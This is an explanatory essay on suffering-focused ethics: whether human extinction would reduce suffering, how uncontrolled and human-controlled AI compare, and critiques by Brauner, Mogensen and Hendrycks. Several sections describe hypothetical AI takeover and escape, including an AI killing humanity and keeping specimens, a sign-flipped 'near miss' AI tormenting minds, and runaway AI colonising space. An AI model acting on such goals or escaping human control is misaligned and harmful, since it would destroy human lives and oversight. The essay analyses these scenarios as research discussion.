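The animals on Earth might not outlive us. *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* covers only cases where nobody controls the planet afterwards, so it leaves out AI takeovers. It notes that the disasters predicted by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky would end all animal sentience. In that case, forests would never grow back over the fields, and estimates of how many insects an abandoned Earth could feed would be irrelevant. If most wild animals have bad lives, their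 disappearance would reduce suffering on Earth, but Tomasik points out that an AI that killed them might also keep specimens and experiment on them.

An AI that had no use for the biosphere might leave it alone. The effects of human extinction on wild animals would then be much the same as if a virus had killed us, at least on Earth.

### Human-controlled or uncontrolled AI

Tomasik expects AI to run any spacefaring civilisation, so he treats the choice between humans and AI successors as a choice between AI that humans control and AI that they don't. When he wrote the essay, his median estimate was that human-level AI would arrive in about 90 years. That now looks far too long, but the comparison does not depend on when human-level AI arrives.

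In the AI essay, Tomasik scores how much suffering each kind might cause, in arbitrary units. He calls the scores "made-up" and does not total them.

| Source | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and parts of programs that can suffer | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme projects that humans would find crazy | −10 | |
| Wild nature that environmentalists preserve, on Earth or elsewhere | | −0.2 |
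| Simulations of nature for environmentalists | | −3 |
| Other simulations that people value for themselves | | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | | −15 |
| Ways to enlarge the universe or make it last longer | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228 |

The figure for experiments is lower because humans have empathy, which already leads people to try to make animal research less painful. But humans also want far more conscious minds than most AIs would. Tomasik's example of an uncontrolled AI is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary system whose only goal is to make paperclips. Once its factories were running, simple machines could do nearly all the work, with no hunger or predation and only a few intelligent robots to supervise. He is sympathetic to the philosopher Susan Schneider's suggestion that a superintelligence might find it more efficient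 to do without consciousness. A future that humans designed to be interesting would need much more novelty, and so perhaps "vastly more sentience".

The two totals differ by about 8%, which is not meaningful given what Tomasik calls "huge error bars". Changing a single guess can reverse the order or widen the gap. Without the 50 points for discoveries that nobody can yet imagine, the human-inspired total would be −278. If the uncontrolled AI wanted to minimise something, such as the number of cancers, it might prefer a smaller universe, and Tomasik would then change its −100 to perhaps +50, which would make its total −60.

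Wild animals barely affect the result. Real and simulated nature together make up 3.2 of the 278 points of suffering in the human-inspired column, or about 1%. Some of the other simulations would contain animals too (Tomasik mentions spiders eating insects on the ceiling at a virtual party), but by his numbers terraforming accounts for very little of the suffering. At this stage, his argument about whether extinction would hurt animals is mostly a comparison of amounts of suffering in digital minds.

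Elsewhere in the essay he says that controlled AI "seems more likely good than bad", though he scores it as slightly worse. Both could be true if control turns out better in most cases but a few terrible ones make it worse on average. For people who want to reduce suffering, he rates work on controlling AI at 4 out of 10 and research on which kind of AI is worse at 10 out of 10.

Human control doesn't guarantee kindness. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, jonleighton and david-veldran (2026) warn that an AI that shares society's present values could make society's moral blind spots permanent. If those values allow factory farming, passing them on to an AI might be bad for animals.

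Comparing averages can also hide how much uncontrolled AIs differ. Gloor (2016) points out in *Suffering-focused AI safety* that some futures in which uncontrolled AI destroys humanity may contain enormously more suffering than others. He recommends "fail-safe" measures to avoid the worst of these futures even if people cannot secure the best one. Tomasik gives the same advice a 10 out of 10, although he admits that anyone able to stop a runaway AI from colonising space could probably have controlled it in the first place.

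### When almost right is worse than wrong

An AI with nearly the right values might be more dangerous than an indifferent one. Tomasik mentions this briefly in the 2014 essay and develops it in *Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned artificial intelligence*, on Reducing Suffering. The later essay is undated, but he recalls events from 2018 in it, so he wrote at least part of it that year or later. It is about what he calls a "near miss", when alignment (the effort to make an AI pursue what people value) almost succeeds.

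Tomasik's extreme case is an AI given a perfect description of human values with a minus sign mistakenly placed in front of it. The AI would minimise what people value instead of maximising it, and fill every galaxy it could reach with torment. Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic, since engineers can build in checks against such errors. But people do make mistakes of this kind. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to warn that an email from hackers was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", which did harm that a gibberish reply would not have done.

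In a milder case, people ask an AI to fill space with happy creatures, and it makes a small mistake in designing their brains. The creatures might live with severe depression or schizophrenia. Each would suffer far less than a mind designed for torment, but there could be astronomically many of them. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't make this mistake, because it wouldn't try to create happy creatures.

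A sign reversal, which would make an AI maximise what it was meant to minimise, is especially bad for anyone who wants to minimise suffering. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain only a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that successfully opposed suffering could prevent at most that millionth, while one with its sign reversed would cause nearly all the rest. On this simple calculation, giving an AI a concern for suffering does more harm than good if the chance of a reversal is above one in a million. Someone who wants to maximise happiness has much to gain and little to lose from giving an AI that goal, as long as happiness is also rare by default.

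If animal advocates persuaded the world to care about insects and the sign of an AI's goals then flipped, the AI would torment insects as well. Advocacy could also backfire in the milder case, where an AI fills the universe with badly made minds. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so by a crude count an AI could simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one person. Many advocates value a cow at more than 1/28 of a human, so by their own standards a universe of badly made cows would be worse than a universe of badly made people. Tomasik still suspects that concern for suffering does more good than harm, at least among people who study such questions, but he is less sure about writing it into an AI's goals.

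Tomasik thinks the risk of a near miss would be close to zero with no alignment research, because nobody would have aimed the AI at human values, and zero with perfect research. The risk peaks somewhere in between. Nobody knows which side of the peak we are on, so more research could raise or lower the risk.

Tomasik says he does not know enough to have a firm opinion on whether near misses are worse overall. An AI that roughly understood human values might at least avoid creating animals that are eaten alive, whereas a paperclip maximiser would be willing to simulate them to learn something useful. Many near-miss AIs might also misunderstand what sentience is and create much less of it than people would. But he thinks reversed values could be so devastating that even a small chance of them might make near misses worse overall. He suggests studying how to avoid near misses rather than trying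 to increase or reduce alignment research as a whole. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* likewise lists research on AI designs with a lower risk of near misses among its most robust approaches.

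## Does the argument favour extinction, and how have others answered it?

Tomasik leans towards thinking that human extinction would reduce suffering in the long run, unless AI caused it. Even if he is right, it does not follow that anyone should try to bring extinction about, or that money spent on preventing it is wasted. Tomasik himself argues against pushing for extinction, but he no longer supports work to prevent it, except where AI would be the cause.

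### Why Tomasik does not campaign for extinction

Tomasik's bluntest reason for not promoting extinction, given on Essays on Reducing Suffering, is that it "is not going to work", because so many people enjoy being alive and want to keep their children safe. He shares the despair of many antinatalists, but thinks people who don't already sympathise will dismiss an angry or jaded message. He would rather antinatalists research the humane slaughter of fish, oppose habitat conservation and spread concern about extreme suffering. Opposing habitat conservation isn't a popular cause either, so the difference in achievability must be one of degree. He also reckons that how much suffering a spacefaring civilisation causes matters far more than when it sets out.

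Tomasik makes a more general case for restraint in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014). His advice is to help people with other values when it costs little, and to stop if they take advantage. In his example, fans of two rival text editors, Emacs and Vi, share a fair. An hour spent organising the fair brings each group 10 sign-ups, while an hour spent on a group's own booth brings that group 15 and its rival none. Each group thinks the other's editor is harmful, so it subtracts half a point for every sign-up its rival gets. The scores, with the Emacs fans' first, are:

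| | Vi fans organise | Vi fans work on their booth |
|---|---|---|
| Emacs fans organise | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
| Emacs fans work on their booth | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

Whatever the other group does, each scores 10 points more by working on its own booth. But if both do so, each gets 7.5 points when it could have had 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Whether it is rational to cooperate in a single round is disputed, but the fair may return next year, and people remember who helped. Tomasik adds that cooperation protects one's reputation and strengthens a norm that benefits everyone, and that the other side's values might be partly right. He also advises against secretly harming other people's values, because secrets tend to come out.

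This model fits extinction badly in one respect, since there would be no next year. But nobody can count on extinction happening. Antinatalists can argue and campaign, and other people will keep responding to that for decades.

Tomasik ends by applying the advice to space colonisation. People who mainly want to reduce suffering should accept others' ambitions to colonise space, so long as the colonisers work harder to reduce the suffering involved. People who want to colonise space should put their effort into making it humane rather than more likely. Even someone who expects colonisation to be very bad gives up little by accepting this bargain if they could not have stopped it anyway.

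Even discouraging births may be a poor way to reduce suffering. In *Antinatalism and reducing suffering*, Magnus Vinding (2021) thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if the campaign that best served antinatalism was also best for all sentient beings. He compares this claim to that of a man who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts and, when a woman says she cares about human welfare, replies that donating to the opera is best for that too.

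He also criticizes Benatar for counting the animals that suffer when people destroy their habitat, but not the births and deaths that would have occurred there. Unlike the point about coincidence, this criticism relies partly on Tomasik's estimates of how many animals humans prevent from existing, which may be far off for an extra person today. Vinding suggests that antinatalists might do more good by defending antinatalism for wild animals.

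### Making bad futures less likely

The programme that grew out of this reasoning aims to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering far greater than all the suffering on Earth so far. In the earlier calculation, the expected suffering from human colonisation was h × H, the chance that humans colonise space times the suffering they would cause. Lowering either number would reduce the expected suffering. Most people who value humanity's survival would resist lowering h through human extinction, but hardly anyone objects to lowering H.

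The programme is also meant to work through cooperation. In *Why altruists should be cooperative*, Vinding (2020) argues that the most worrying s-risks probably involve agents who cause suffering deliberately, and that most of these would result from conflict or animosity. If so, a movement that provokes hatred could make the worst outcomes more likely. He imagines two factions that each achieve 80% of their aims by compromising, when fighting for everything might have left both with much less. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* recommends tolerance, democracy, trade and global governance for similar reasons.

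According to the anonymous *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ*, trying to increase the risk of extinction would be very bad even by negative utilitarian standards. The main reason it gives is that no future and a decent future differ much less than a decent future and a terrible one. To put invented numbers on this, let an empty future score 0, a decent one −1 and a terrible one −100, and let the chance of a terrible one be 10%. The expected score of a human future is then

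0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−100) = −10.9.

Halving the chance of a terrible future improves the score to −5.95. The empty future still scores best, so the size of the gap does not settle the matter. The conclusion depends on two practical claims: that people can influence how the future goes, and that trying to prevent any future would fail and turn possible allies into enemies. If that hostility raised the chance of a terrible future from 10% to 12%, the score would fall to −12.88.

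The same FAQ warns against irreversible decisions, because future discoveries about pleasure and pain might change what negative utilitarians care about. It also considers a case where the two sides do conflict. Shelters that helped a few people survive a disaster might be bad from a negative utilitarian point of view, since the civilisation they rebuilt could have less humane values. It advises negative utilitarians to tell the builders about this risk but not to obstruct them, and perhaps to agree that both sides will spend their money on something they both want.

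### The case for preventing extinction

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz set out the opposing case. They add up welfare across all beings, so an extra happy life makes the world better and an extra miserable one makes it worse. Nearly all future beings would live in scenarios where our descendants colonise space, so the argument is mostly about what those scenarios would be like.

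Brauner and Grosse-Holz first imagine that humanity spreads into space much as it is now, taking animals along. Their model gives a positive result if each being's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and a negative one if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. A person with a million times as many neurons as some insect counts for a million of those insects under the first rule but only a thousand under the second, so the second rule gives suffering wild animals far more influence on the total. They conclude that extrapolating from the present leaves the answer unclear.

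Brauner and Grosse-Holz make more progress by asking what future people will want. Our descendants' preferences about others might match what we would want after careful reflection, be unrelated to it, or be its exact opposite. The exact opposite seems unlikely, because there are so many other things to want. Powerful descendants would therefore be more likely to create happy minds on purpose than miserable ones. Suffering could still arise as a side effect, for instance in digital minds used as tools, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the deliberately created happiness could plausibly outweigh it. They estimate that human colonisation of space looks bad only to people who give suffering much more weight than happiness.

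The possibility that wiser descendants would decide against colonising space if it turned out to be a bad idea adds little reason for hope. People good enough to hold back would probably have colonised humanely, while indifferent or malicious ones would go ahead regardless. In a model where the value of the future probably lay between −0.9 and 0.9, the option of holding back was worth 0.07.

The remaining arguments matter most to pessimists. If humans died out, something worse might colonise space in our place. If humans survived, they might discover suffering that already exists elsewhere and relieve it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote David Pearce's point that only humans or their successors could end the cruelty in the rest of the living world. Work against extinction often also promotes peace and helps prevent disasters that people would survive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that the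 long-term benefit of preventing such disasters is about half that of preventing extinction.

Even so, they find that someone with a strong, settled focus on suffering and otherwise unusual values would probably consider most of this work "somewhat unexciting or neutral". Work on AI is the exception, since an uncontrolled AI would probably colonise space too.

### What the critics dispute

Critics with suffering-focused views begin by objecting to how welfare is added up. They compare two possible worlds. In the first, everyone is extremely happy and nobody suffers. In the second, a much larger number of people live in nothing but agony, alongside an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. If that population is big enough, the second world has the higher total welfare and counts as better on this method, which philosophers call the Very Repugnant Conclusion. The critics avoid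 it by denying that any number of mildly good lives can make up for agony, so they can agree that most future beings will be happy and still not want that future.

A problem with this reply is that if no amount of happiness outweighs extreme suffering, a tiny chance of one terrible life could count against an otherwise perfect world. The critics answer that views which simply add up happiness and suffering have the same problem with tiny chances of enormous happiness. That seems right, but it means both views have implications that are hard to accept.

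People also disagree about how hard it is to create something good. Many think a good life needs several things at once, such as freedom, friendship, knowledge and variety, but that intense pain is very bad on its own. A future civilisation could therefore fail in many ways to achieve what is valuable and still cause a great deal of suffering by accident. Someone who gives equal weight to happiness and suffering might accept this objection, because it concerns how often people will succeed in creating something good.

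The critics also doubt that replacement colonisers would cause enough suffering to make extinction worse. They treat human colonisation as certain. On that assumption, if others had a 10% chance of replacing us, they would have to cause more than ten times as much suffering as we would, instead of the five times calculated earlier.

The disagreement about rescuing others from suffering depends on how much more future people will spend on altruistic aims than on the opposite, such as cruelty. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess 40 times as much, while the critics think 10 times is the most anyone should assume. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also guess that there is a 20% chance the universe already contains beings or things we would care about, and that if it does, a quarter of altruistic resources would go to relieving what is bad for them. The table gives the shares of resources that would relieve and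 create suffering, and the ratio at which the two are equal.

| Altruistic to anti-altruistic spending | Relieves suffering | Creates suffering |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 1 | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 21 to 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 10 to 1 | 4.5% | 10% |

Nobody has evidence that could distinguish 40 from 10 here, so the estimate gives little support to either side. It also leaves out suffering that people cause unintentionally, which is most of what Tomasik fears.

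The two sides differ on whether happiness can make up for extreme suffering, and on how reliably power will serve good ends. They agree more in practice. The critics reject any attempt to increase the risk of extinction, because it would discredit the cause of reducing suffering and might bring about other catastrophes. They mainly want money to be spent on improving the future rather than on preventing extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz similarly think that people with very suffering-focused views would plausibly find projects to improve the future more attractive.

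### Do extra happy lives count for nothing?

Many people who reject negative utilitarianism still accept the procreation asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable person makes the world worse but creating a happy one does not make it better. This view seems to favour extinction, because some future people will be miserable and the happiness of the rest would not offset their misery.

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, argues that this does not follow. He uses outcomes like these, where the numbers show how well each person's life goes and anything below zero is not worth living:

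| | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| Outcome B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Outcome C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

B only adds two lives worth living to A, so according to the asymmetry A is not better than B. C seems better than B, because Csaba gains 4 and Beom-seok loses only 2. If A were better than C, it would then also have to be better than B. So A is not better than C, even though C adds a miserable life and the asymmetry gives no weight to the happy life C also adds.

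The usual argument for extinction assumes that something bad plus something neutral must add up to something bad. Mogensen shows that people who accept the asymmetry have good reason to reject this assumption. The same reasoning makes it hard for them to say that human survival would be better than extinction, because neutral additions can cancel good things as well as bad ones.

Tomasik could reject the step from B to C. If −1 stands for a life that includes unbearable suffering, he would not agree that Csaba's gain makes up for what happens to Beom-seok. Another of Mogensen's points does apply to Tomasik. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that negative utilitarianism would favour the painless death of all humans. Mogensen replies that this overlooks other animals, whose suffering would continue. Strictly, negative utilitarianism favours a world without any sentient beings, and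 human extinction is desirable only if it reduces suffering overall. Tomasik tries to estimate whether it would.

### Extinction with happy successors

If a superintelligent AI killed everyone, almost all philosophers would agree that the deaths were terrible, but they disagree about what else would be bad. Some think only the suffering and early deaths would be bad, so humanity could die out without anything bad happening if everyone freely chose to have no children. Others think even that would be a tragedy, because of the lives, art and knowledge that would never exist. Most of those who think a world without people would be better, including Benatar, still condemn killing as a way to bring it about.

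These positions mainly compare a world with people to one without them. After an AI takeover, the world would also contain the AI and perhaps vast numbers of other digital minds. It may also be unclear whether humanity had died out. Many people would hesitate to call it extinction if, as Mogensen imagines, no human bodies remained but computers ran billions of minds originally copied from human brains.

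Some people might welcome such successors. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warns that utilitarians at AI companies might accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of a cosmos full of blissful AIs. He criticizes total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest sum of happiness minus suffering. If AIs could feel more pleasure than humans from the same resources, the theory implies that the AIs should get those resources. Philosophers have long objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster" that gets more pleasure from resources than anyone else, and Hendrycks thinks AIs could become real ones. He discusses a proposal by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom in which such AIs would get 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%.

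Hendrycks has weaker evidence about what people at AI companies would do. He cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that roughly one in ten people working in AI would accept human extinction because they expect AI to be morally better than us, but this is one person's impression, not a survey. Hendrycks also acknowledges that perhaps none of the people he names endorse extinction, but he worries that they might one day have to choose between guaranteeing human survival and keeping open the chance of immense happiness. But total utilitarians have their own reason to be careful, since an AI that escaped human control might pursue goals that have nothing to do with happiness.

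The essay attributes much of the problem to impartiality, the principle that a being's species should not affect how much its welfare counts. It instead recommends Eigenism, which weights our concern for others by how closely we are connected to them. Eigenism would protect humans from replacement, but an insect in a distant forest is connected to hardly anyone, so the suffering that worries Tomasik might count for very little.

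Tomasik is at least as impartial as the people Hendrycks criticizes, so impartiality can't explain the difference between the utilitarian hope and his fear. Suppose AIs filled the galaxy with a trillion blissful minds and a million minds in agony. Even if each life of agony were as bad as a thousand blissful lives are good, a total utilitarian would count this as a great success, because the happiness would outweigh the suffering by a thousand to one. Tomasik would prefer an empty galaxy. They could agree on every fact about those minds and disagree only about whether the happiness of some can make up for the agony of others.

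Forecasts still matter to both total utilitarians and Tomasik. A total utilitarian who came to expect mostly miserable AIs would share Tomasik's fear. Tomasik would lose that fear only if he expected almost no extreme suffering.
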